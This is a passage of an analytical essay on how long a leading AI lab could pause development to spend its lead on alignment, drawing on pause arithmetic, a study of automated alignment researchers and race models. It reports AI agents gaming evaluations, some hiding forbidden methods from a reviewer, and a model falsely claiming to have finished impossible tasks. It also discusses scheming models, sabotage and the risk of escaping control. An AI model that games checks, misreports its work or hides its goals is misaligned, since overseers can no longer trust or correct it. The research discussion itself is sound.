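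### From a gap to a pause

How long a leader can stop without losing its place depends on how far ahead it is and how fast the follower is moving:

usable pause = capability gap ÷ follower's speed

A useful unit for measuring the gap is the progress month, which is what the field achieves in a month at today's rate. At that rate, a gap of six progress months allows a pause of six months. Once AI does much of the research, labs could move several times faster, and the same gap would then allow a shorter pause.

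Suppose a leader is six progress months ahead. For three months it works at five times today's speed while the follower works at twice today's speed. The leader advances by 15 progress months and the follower by 6, so the gap grows from 6 to 15. If the leader then stops and the follower averages three times today's speed, the follower closes the gap in five months. The leader's advantage in capability has more than doubled, but it can stop for less time than it could have at the beginning.

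The follower's speed is the unknown number in this example. After those three months, the follower has reached the level at which the leader could work at five times today's speed. If speed depended only on how good a lab's AI was, the follower would now work that fast too, and would catch up in three months instead of five. The example uses three times today's speed for the follower, which assumes that something else is holding it back, perhaps a shortage of chips.

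As a rule of thumb, if a follower is just like the leader but three months behind, it will stay three months behind however fast progress becomes, and the leader can pause for three months. A fast takeoff therefore doesn't lengthen the pause just by widening the capability gap. It need not shorten the pause either, but it makes an error about the follower much more serious. If the follower had somehow reached 25 times today's speed, which *AI 2040* expects racing labs to reach by the middle of 2030, a gap of 15 progress months would last 18 days.

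A leader that wants to stay in front can't pause for the whole length of its lead. It has to restart before the follower catches up, and it may need time to bring capability work back to full speed. It would also want to keep some lead in case the next system needs checking too.

### What lets a follower catch up sooner

Theft can shrink a lead very quickly. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can be copied like any other file, and whoever has them can run the model without having developed it. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that China is well behind in the AI 2027 scenario until it steals OpenBrain's weights in early 2027. When OpenBrain later has to decide whether to slow down, China is only a few months behind. OpenBrain still has that lead because it has kept improving its models since the theft.

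A stolen model also speeds up the thief's research. If theft cut the gap in the earlier example from 15 progress months to 3, and the stolen model raised the follower's speed from three times today's to four, the pause would fall from five months to about three weeks. A paused leader is especially exposed because it isn't building anything newer, so the stolen copy doesn't go out of date. The time a pause buys therefore depends heavily on the lab's security.

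Distillation is slower but doesn't require a break-in. A developer collects a rival model's outputs and trains its own model to imitate them. According to Tom's Hardware, many people believe Chinese labs have made much of their recent progress this way, though several of those labs deny it. In October 2026, Anthropic described new defences against distillation, and American labs increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is valuable training material. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at hacking than its other scores would predict. One possible reason is that American models often refuse to help with hacking, which would leave a rival fewer good answers to copy.

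Distillation requires access to a model, so it mostly helps a follower approach the leader's public models. A lab that paused without releasing its best model would therefore keep the part of its lead that comes from that model. If it released the model at the start of the pause, rivals could distill from it for as long as the pause lasted. Withholding the model would, however, mean forgoing the revenue it could earn from customers.

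Engineers also spread ideas when they change employers. They can't legally take the code, but they know which experiments failed, so the new employer can skip them. Movement from America to China seems limited so far. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research cited in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much and have less computing power to offer. Qian concludes that even if a brain drain occurred, it would not change frontier progress during a pause. Pay and computing power aren't barriers to moving between American labs, which compete for the same people and can match one another's pay. Staff moves therefore probably do more to shorten a lab's lead over its American rivals, which is the lead that matters most to a company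 acting alone.

### What computing power adds

An advantage in computing power lets the leader pause for longer if it keeps the follower slow. Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that its abundant electricity can't make up for this. By the manufacturers' headline figures, Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs about 25 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT when running a model. Chinese developers have got around export controls by renting Nvidia chips in datacentres elsewhere in Asia, but the US government has tightened the rules on that too. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases as a result.

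In the worked example, restrictions that cut the follower's speed from three times today's speed to twice today's speed would extend the pause from five months to seven and a half. But the restrictions would have to apply to the nearest follower. Export controls don't slow an American rival that can buy the same Nvidia chips as the leader, and they could help it if they leave more chips for American companies.

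Computing power also affects how much safety research the leader can do during its lead. A lab with a large stock of chips can run many more copies of its existing models on that research than a lab with few, while it holds back from training better ones. Two labs that each pause for six weeks could therefore do very different amounts of safety research, though what it might achieve in a few months is a separate question.

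### Spending the lead gradually

Instead of stopping, a lab could move part of its computing power to safety, which would slow its capability work. Suppose, as in the comparison of Plans C and D, that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of computing power. A lab that diverted 20% of its computing power would then slow down by about 11%, since the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89.

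The square-root rule is a fairly arbitrary assumption. Moving a fifth of the lab's chips to other work would slow it by 20% if speed rose in direct proportion to computing power, and by about 7% if speed followed the cube root. Published figures don't settle which is closest. Globaia estimates that computing power grows fivefold a year, so under the square-root rule, and with nothing else changing, the speed of progress should more than double each year. But Epoch finds a steady gain of 14 points a year since September 2024. Perhaps computing power matters less than the rule implies, or perhaps each further point is harder to gain and this offsets the growth in computing power. In the second case, the rule could still describe what happens when a lab diverts a fifth of its chips.

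Under this assumption, diverting a small share of computing power to safety work slows a lab very little. The table shows how long a seven-week lead would last against a rival that progresses as fast as the lab would without the diversion, and how much safety work the lab could do in that time. The last column gives that work in weeks of the whole lab's computing power.

| Share moved to safety | Slowdown | Time until the lead is gone | Computing power spent on safety |
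|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 66 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 50% | 29% | 24 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 100% (a full stop) | 100% | 7 weeks | 7 weeks |

A lab that diverts a fifth of its computing power gets almost twice as much safety work for the same lead as a lab that stops completely, because capability work has diminishing returns and losing the first few chips slows it least. But those 13 weeks' worth of safety work arrive over more than a year, while the lab's models keep getting more capable. A lab that has just caught its model sabotaging experiments needs the work done before it builds the next one, so a full stop may be worth it even though it uses more of the lead for the same amount of work.

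Working 11% more slowly would add about six weeks to a takeoff that would otherwise last a year. A lab that began with a seven-week lead could therefore give a fifth of its computing power to safety throughout and still finish about a week ahead. But it would have to estimate its lead correctly, and in June 2026 it wasn't even clear from public scores whether OpenAI or Anthropic was in front.

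## What a few months of extra alignment work could achieve

A lab that knew the length of its lead would still have to decide when to use it. In their alignment roadmap for *AI 2040*, Greenblatt and Larsen advise a responsible leader with a lead of up to a year to keep building more capable AI until the AI can do nearly all of the lab's safety research. They say the lab should then pause, spend most of its lead making that AI trustworthy, and hand over to it.

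### From preparation to handoff

Greenblatt and Larsen think the first phase, preparation, has already begun. AI models are still too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research, so a lab can use this time to prepare for models that could do both. It will need tests that reveal how such models really behave, and building them may be the hardest part of the plan. The phase ends when AI makes the labour that goes into AI research about three times faster.

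From then on, models may be capable of scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. They are also much more useful, so the lab has them do safety research under safeguards while it keeps building better ones. It can also have them work on gaining more time, for instance by designing equipment that would let countries verify an AI agreement.

The pause should begin when the lab's AI could automate both AI development and the continuing safety work if it were trustworthy. A model that capable can still be scheming, so the lab uses the pause to try to detect and fix any scheming. The lab also trains the model to improve at the kinds of safety research where it lags, without making it more capable in general.

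The lab then hands strategic decisions to its AI systems as well. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends doing this when AI is only slightly more capable than the job requires. The systems also have to be good at the job, since an honest AI with poor judgement could still build a dangerous successor.

The lab should have some of its lead left when the pause ends, because its AI systems will need time to build their successors carefully while rivals close in. A lab with a six-month lead might, for example, pause for five months and keep one in reserve.

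Greenblatt and Larsen expect real labs to build more capable models too quickly, but also to make the opposite mistake of insisting that people stay in charge after they can no longer follow what is happening. Control would then drift to AI systems that nobody had prepared to hold it.

### Why the plan is to pause late

If AI doubled the productivity of safety research every four months, a lab's three-month pause a year from now would achieve eight times as much as one today. The later pause would also let researchers study the models they were worried about, instead of today's weaker ones, which might behave differently.

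The danger in waiting is that the lead may disappear first. A rival might steal the leader's model or make a breakthrough of its own. A simple rule weighs the benefit of waiting against this danger:

keep waiting while growth in safety research productivity > risk of losing the lead

Both rates are monthly and compounded continuously. If the value of each week of the pause doubles every four months, it grows by about 17% a month (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 4). A lab with a 10% monthly risk of losing its lead should therefore wait, and one with a 25% risk should spend its lead now. After four months, the first lab would have a 67% chance of still having its lead. Since each week of the pause would then be worth twice as much, waiting would multiply the pause's expected value by 1.34. The second lab would have a 37% chance of still having its lead, so waiting would multiply the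 expected value by 0.74. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has a good estimate of either rate.

The growth rate has to be that of safety research, which may be slower than that of capability work. If safety research took eight months to double in productivity, it would grow by less than 9% a month, and a 10% risk would be enough to make waiting a mistake. The risk has to include everything that could stop the lab from using its lead, such as its own models escaping control or its executives deciding not to pause. The rule also assumes that every week of a pause is equally valuable. If the first few weeks are worth the most, the lab should spend a little of its lead early and save the rest.

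Greenblatt and Larsen's choice of stopping point fits this rule. They expect that once AI is capable enough for a handoff, the bottleneck will be how quickly people can check its work. Smarter AI would then produce research faster than anyone could safely use it. Growth in useful output would fall towards zero, so even a small risk of losing the lead would be a reason to spend it.

Pausing earlier could make sense in some cases. A lab that couldn't keep its models under control until a later pause might have to pause sooner, and a lab with an unusually long lead could pause both early and late. Poor security can also favour slowing down early. If China's progress came mostly from stolen American models, slowing the American labs would slow China too, so they would lose little of their lead. But this works only if all the American labs slow down together, so it wouldn't help a leader acting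 alone.

### What automated researchers can already do

The case for waiting depends on AI becoming good at alignment research, and Anthropic has begun to measure this. In an earlier experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. A broader study followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour:

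- agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs
- giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards
- obeying instructions hidden in documents
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- showing social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting loopholes in a task
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open-weight model. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and received its scores on three to five tests. The agent repeated this for up to 48 hours and could see what the other agents had found. The agents couldn't train on the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge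 or following instructions.

The agents improved the models on all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. For every failure, the leading method also raised the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people had to submit their ideas without testing them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck alone would have raised it. Anthropic used the deception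 failure as its example, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%. But the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of those.

Still, an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. For problems like these, researchers' ideas no longer seem to be the scarce resource.

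Another part of the study comes closer to what a paused lab would have to do. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That is impressive for two and a half days' work, but Sonnet 5 chose its solution using the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. The two models were only two points apart on Epoch's index, or about seven weeks of progress at the usual rate. In a fast takeoff, a lab might have to align a model much further ahead of the one doing the work.

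During a three-month pause, a lab could run about 45 of these two-day searches in a row, or hundreds at once if it had plenty of chips. Time would therefore hardly limit its work on failures it can already measure. This reasoning doesn't extend to hidden sabotage like Agent-4's, because the lab has no reliable test for it and the model may be trying to pass whatever tests there are. The study's first title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, left out this limit, but the later title makes it clear by adding "well-characterized".

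Chen and colleagues also warn that harder failures may appear only when a model has been working by itself for days. If one experiment takes three days instead of half an hour, researchers can run less than a hundredth as many in the same time. Capability researchers usually get quicker feedback, so alignment research could fall behind even if AI speeds up both fields. The study also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

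A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but a few tried to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the study's reported results came from these attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but future models might not.

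### Judging whether a model is safe

An agent can use a score to check whether its model has stopped flattering users, but no score can establish that a new model is safe enough to take over a lab's research. Someone has to judge that from a great deal of indirect evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AIs acting as researchers could get this badly wrong even if none of them were scheming. The lab would then hand over its research to a misaligned system that it sincerely believed was safe.

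They argue partly that developers train AI to produce work people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss. Some may be errors nobody would think to look for. For example, an AI might write a test for scheming and choose a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, note that models already oversell their work. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, the model claimed 29% of the time that it had finished. People can catch most such errors today, but that will be harder when nobody knows the right answer.

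Evidence can also look stronger than it is. If a lab runs ten independent tests, each with an even chance of missing a scheming model, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If one shared flaw causes all the misses, perhaps because copies of the same AI designed the tests, the chance is still one in two. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the flaw, but by then a lab that trusted these tests might have put a misaligned model in charge.

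All this limits how much alignment research AI can help get done during a pause. If people do a tenth of the work themselves because they can't trust AI with it, the project can go at most ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. A three-month pause would then produce at most 30 months' worth of ordinary research, and probably much less.

### Are a few months enough?

Greenblatt expects a few months of extra alignment work to help a lot, and thinks that spending the lead this way would more than halve the risk of takeover. The roadmap relies heavily on trial and error. Researchers would build tests, train the AI to do better on them and hold some tests back to check that the improvement was real. Since a scheming model would hide its scheming, they would also create misaligned models on purpose and practise on those. If that worked, alignment would become more like an ordinary engineering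 problem, and a lab with fast AI researchers could go through many rounds of trial and error in three months.

Larsen wrote the roadmap with Greenblatt but thinks that even a leader who followed Plan C would probably lose control. Kokotajlo agrees, and explained why in a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Clever misaligned models might conceal their goals until they no longer needed to, so developers can't count on seeing a failure while there is still time to fix it. He also expects that labs will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. An aligned system may also take longer to build than a misaligned one.

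Needing several stops is a problem for a plan built around one late pause. Four stops of six weeks each would take nearly six months, which is longer than most leads between American labs. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, and that people working without AI probably couldn't solve it in ten years. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could solve it in a few years, but only if they were already aligned. Plan C gives a lab months to reach that point. In another interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called the better ending of *AI 2027*, in which developers pause at the last minute to solve alignment, a "terrifying path".

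Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, doubt that current methods will work at all. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its Technical Governance Team argues that developers are on course to build superintelligence with "little to no understanding" of how it works. The team thinks gaining enough understanding could take decades and wants an international halt in the meantime. Such sceptics often doubt that AI can shorten that time, because they think any AI able to do the hardest alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust.

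A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog is much more hopeful. It argues that existing training techniques can probably align early human-level AI without any deep breakthrough, at least under ideal circumstances. Someone sure of those circumstances could expect ordinary development to be enough. But the post also warns that an ordinary attempt could plausibly go wrong, and that nobody can yet predict which attempts will. A few extra months could then be very valuable, because the lab could use them to discover that an attempt had failed and try again.

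People who expect ordinary development to succeed and people who think alignment needs decades can therefore agree that a few months would change little. The extra months matter most to someone who thinks a lab might otherwise fall just short of success. For example, someone might believe that alignment could take anywhere from one month to ten years, with each doubling of the time equally likely to bring success. On that view, extending a lab's time from three months to six would raise its chance of success by about 14 percentage points, while extending it from 12 months to 15 would add only about 5. If the same person came to believe that the work needed at least five years, both gains would disappear.

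Much of the disagreement is about whether dangerous failures leave traces that people can find. If failures in real models leave traces, as Agent-4's do, a lab has evidence to work from, and Greenblatt's rounds of testing and fixing could make progress within months. If they don't, a lab could use its whole lead without learning whether its fixes had worked. The August 2026 study can't settle this, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

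### Letting a rival overtake

A leading lab could escape the deadline by giving up first place, working only on alignment and passing the results to the new leader. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self-immolation" and think a chief executive would be quite unlikely to allow it. They also find it quite plausible that people will later see it as the obviously right choice.

Greenblatt and Larsen take seriously the objection that the new leader might ignore the results, but they warn that this is a convenient belief for a lab that wants to stay ahead. Whether a rival adopts a method depends a lot on the method's safety tax, the added expense or delay of using it. A rival could add 2,400 training examples at almost no cost, and Chen and colleagues have already published their code. A company in a close race would be much less likely to adopt a method that slowed its research by a third.

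But a leader can share inexpensive methods without giving up its lead. Giving up the lead is worthwhile only if it produces research the lab couldn't have done while staying ahead, or persuades governments to act. The research might also suffer, because a lab that stopped building more capable models would be studying increasingly outdated ones, while its rival's new models might fail in ways the old ones never had. The rival could let the lab's researchers work on its latest models, but it wouldn't have to.

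A rough calculation shows how likely the rival must be to use the leader's results for stepping aside to be worthwhile. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 40% if the leader spends some of its lead and 25% if labs race. Suppose the results would raise a racing rival's chance from 25% to 60%, a figure chosen for illustration. The leader should then step aside if it thinks the rival is more than 43% likely to use them. If the results would raise the rival's chance only to 40%, stepping aside would at best match spending some of the lead, and only if the rival was certain to use them.

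## What models of technology races predict the leader will do

How much of its lead a lab can spend on safety without losing it also depends on how its rivals react. In race models, each competitor trades speed against safety, and the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. In the best-known model of an AI race, the leader spends its whole lead on safety, which conflicts with the expectation that it would race.

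### A leader that spends everything

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

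A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with safety below s − Δ. By going just below that level, it would get a victory worth almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore prefers to overtake when

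s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking this, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The table shows the result when the leader is 0.2 ahead.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Safety as a multiple of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 2 |
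| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 5 |

In the middle row, the follower would have to keep its safety just under 0.2 to overtake, so overtaking is worth almost 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth half the leader's safety level of 0.4, which is 0.2, so the follower has no reason to overtake. If the leader had chosen 0.5, overtaking would have been worth almost 0.3 and letting the leader win only 0.25, so the leader would have lost.

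A leader can spend more than its lead on safety and still win because the follower cares about safety too. When enmity is 0.5, the follower could win by dropping most of its precautions, but winning wouldn't be worth the extra danger to it.

The formula assumes that the leader chooses first. If both teams choose at once, there are other equilibria, in which the leader's safety can be anywhere from Δ to Δ/e. A follower that expects to lose is no worse off if it cuts its own precautions, and the leader then has to be less safe to stay in front. But the leader never goes below Δ, because that level is enough to hold off a follower that takes no precautions, and choosing less safety would add danger and gain nothing.

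Even if the leader spends its whole lead on safety, the risk of disaster may still be high. If complete safety took a year, a lead of 0.2 would be about ten weeks. With an enmity of 1, the leader would spend all ten weeks on safety and still have an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

The forecast that the leader will spend almost none of its lead on alignment therefore requires an assumption that this model leaves out. Either the leader must value the part of the lead it doesn't spend, or it must believe the danger is smaller than it is in the model.

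### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, where a larger μ means that capability matters more and cutting corners matters less. With n teams, the equilibrium levels of safety, capped at 1, are:

- no information: s = μ/(en)
- private information: s = x/(en − e + 1)

With no information, a team doesn't know even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this roughly described AI in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take bigger risks. The table applies their formulas to two teams with μ = 1. The public-information figures are averages over all possible gaps between the teams.

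| Enmity | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

The risk is lowest when teams can't tell whether the race is close. Once they can, a leader that is barely ahead has to drop nearly all its precautions. A leader that is far ahead can keep more of them, but when enmity is 1, close races add more risk than one-sided races remove.

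Extra competitors make close races more common. With capabilities drawn between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two teams is a third when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. At enmity 1 with public information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%. When capabilities are private and matter a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the weak teams that gamble are less likely to win.

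Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the same model a promise by firms to share very large profits. If this promise made the leader's win worth half as much to the follower as a win of its own, instead of nothing, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5. A leader 0.2 ahead could then raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.4.

### When a lead doesn't guarantee victory

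A real leader can't be sure of winning by a hair, so it might keep some of its lead as insurance. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend Armstrong's model to cover this. In their version, the side that is ahead after paying for its precautions is only more likely to win:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × remaining lead))

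The number m measures how decisive the race is. When m is very large, even the smallest lead is enough to win, as in Armstrong's model, and luck matters more as m gets smaller. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Suppose m is 10, so that a leader who is 0.2 ahead would win 88% of the time if neither side took precautions. If enmity is 1 and both sides know the gap, in equilibrium the leader chooses safety of 0.29 and the follower 0.15. The lead shrinks to about 0.06, so the leader gives up roughly two-thirds of its advantage and wins 65% of the time. With other values of m, the leader gives up between two-thirds and all of its advantage, unless luck matters so much that both sides choose complete safety. Doubt about who will win therefore makes the leader keep some of its lead, but it still gives up most of it.

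The leader may also be unsure how far ahead it is. Suppose that any lead, however small, wins the race, that enmity is 1, and that the leader thinks its lead is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.25. If it chooses a safety level of 0.15, it wins either way and its expected payoff is 0.15. If it chooses 0.25, it wins only half the time and its expected payoff is 0.125. It therefore chooses 0.15, spending three-quarters of its expected lead of 0.2. If the two possible leads were 0.1 and 0.3, it would do better to choose 0.3 and risk losing, even though 0.3 is more than its expected lead.

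A leader that badly underestimates its lead uses little of it for safety. If it is 0.2 ahead but believes it is only 0.02 ahead, it chooses safety of 0.02 and wastes nine-tenths of its lead. Labs could easily make this mistake, since each has to guess what its rivals are holding back. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of American scientists in the Second World War, who feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

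### When the leader thinks the risk is small

In Armstrong's model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Executives may believe the danger is much milder. That difference wouldn't matter if even the smallest lead guaranteed victory, because the leader could use its whole lead for precautions and still win, and would do so for even a slight reduction in risk. But when victory is uncertain, precautions lower the leader's chance of winning.

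Suppose the same leader is 0.2 ahead, with m at 10 and enmity at 1, but both sides believe that a careless winner would cause a disaster only half the time. If the leader raised its safety from 0 to 0.01, the risk it sees would fall from 50% to 49.5%, but its chance of winning would fall from about 88% to 87%. The lower chance of winning outweighs the added safety, so the leader takes no precautions and keeps its entire lead.

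For this leader, the tipping point is a risk of about 54%. If it believes careless development is less risky than that, it spends none of its lead on alignment. If m is 20, so that a lead of 0.2 would win 98% of the time, the tipping point falls to about 26%. Greenblatt's 45% estimate of the takeover risk under Plan D lies between these two tipping points. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two competing countries, assumes that racing is 85% safe. A lab that believed this would spend none of its lead on alignment in either case, because a 15% risk is below both tipping points.

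The values of m are invented, so the exact thresholds mean little. But the example shows that a leader could take a substantial risk of disaster seriously and still race if it also doubted it would win.

A leader might also think the technology would be more dangerous if a rival controlled it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the name "Saviour's Trap" for a race between competitors with different beliefs about safety. In Armstrong's terms, distrust of a rival's precautions has much the same effect as enmity, because it makes the rival's victory less attractive. Two labs could therefore race as hard as enemies would if each thought itself the more careful one.

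### When a bigger lead is worth more

In Armstrong's model, a lab gains nothing extra by winning by a wide margin. A real lab may make more money or have more influence the further ahead it finishes, in which case spending some of its lead on safety would reduce those gains.

To see how much this matters, suppose the smallest lead wins, enmity is 1 and the follower takes no precautions. A safe victory is now worth 1 plus v times the leader's remaining lead, so the leader chooses s to maximize

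s × (1 + v(Δ − s))

If v is large enough for the leader to keep any of its lead, its best choice is to spend s = Δ/2 + 1/(2v). With a lead of 0.2 and v = 10, the leader spends 0.15, three-quarters of its lead, even though keeping the whole lead would triple the value of a safe victory. However large v is, the leader spends at least half its lead, because a bigger prize is worthless if disaster is certain.

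Even a leader that is sure to win whether or not it spends its lead will keep it for a much smaller reward if it thinks the danger is moderate. Suppose it believes careless development would cause a disaster half the time, and it values a safe victory at 1, or at 1.25 if it keeps its whole lead. Spending nothing is then worth 0.5 × 1.25, or 0.625. Spending the whole lead would raise the chance of safety to 60% but forfeit the bonus, so it is worth only 0.6.

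*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an extreme case of this. Each side's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a side that slows down for safety is worse off, and both cut alignment to the minimum they can get away with. But the payoff leaves out any harm from accidents, so the model's assumptions almost guarantee this result.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how strong the reward for being early would have to be. The model has three equally capable labs, each with half of its computing power in capability research. The takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If all three labs slowed down enough to take one month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. A lab that slowed down alone would get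 only about a third of that benefit.

Gan finds that impatience for profits and each lab's disregard for the harm it might do to the others account for less than a tenth of the pressure needed to keep the labs racing this fast. The rest must come from competition for a commercial prize, though the advantage of being early needn't be enormous. In Gan's model, a lab a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize. At a lower risk of 25%, less competitive pressure is needed to keep the labs racing at this speed.

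Gan assumed the racing speed and then fitted the reward to it, so this isn't independent evidence that labs will race. The labs also start even and can't change their plans during the race, so none of them has a lead to spend. The model does suggest that restraint by one lab might substantially reduce the risk. If one lab almost stops capability research, the other two cut the share of their computing power that goes to it from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. But the lab that held back then has almost no chance of winning the prize.

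### When the leader can watch its rival

In the models described so far, each competitor chooses only once, but a lab can spend some of its lead, see how its rivals respond and then decide again.

Economists have studied races with many stages since the 1980s, mainly to understand patents. In models by Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and by Harris and Vickers (1987), firms observe each other's progress and adjust their effort to the gap. A follower that is far enough behind may give up, and the leader no longer has to hurry. If the follower could leap ahead with one discovery, it stays in the race and the leader has to keep working. These models don't include safety risks from the research, so a leader that slows down only saves money, while a leader in an AI race could use the time for alignment.

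In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study two states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. They find that a follower with little capability, or only moderate hostility to the leader, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A leader facing such a follower can take its time, but letting the follower catch up may create a more dangerous race. A capable and very hostile follower is willing to use the risky technology while it is still behind, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

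Han and colleagues divide the race into rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a safe team advances one step per round and gives up some of its payoff to take precautions, while an unsafe team moves faster but risks a setback that hurts only itself. If the unsafe team moves 1.5 steps per round, a leader that is two steps ahead can stay safe for four rounds before the other team catches up, or stay safe for two rounds and then speed up with half its lead left. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that outsiders will discover the unsafe team's shortcuts, in which case nobody adopts its product.

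Starting carefully is less risky for a leader that can change course later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a lead gives the leader time to respond, because a rival has to close the gap before it can get ahead. A leader that can see its rivals clearly doesn't need to race from the start just in case one of them does.

In a similar game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people race for a prize of 100 units over at least five rounds, and nine on average. Unsafe development moves a player 1.5 steps instead of one and earns 1.4 units more per round whatever the opponent does. This bonus comes to less than 13 units over an average race, so the prize is the larger incentive. Falling behind pushes players towards unsafe choices, which suggests that a leader might be careful until it has used up its lead and then abandon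 its precautions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more players and finds that language models follow more extreme policies than people do. Neither experiment is a good test of how labs would treat a shared catastrophe, because the setback in the game affects only the player who took the risk.

Of the multi-round models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to the choice a leading lab faces. Two firms can race, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed pace, and whenever the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, so a lead is valuable in itself.

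Of the two main patterns, racing and pacing, only racing can last when the risk is low, and only pacing can last when it is high. In between, either can last, and the leader's choice depends on what it expects from its rival. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader stops until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. It may give up its whole lead, because it expects the rival to slow down too once they are level. If it expects the rival to race regardless, it races as well.

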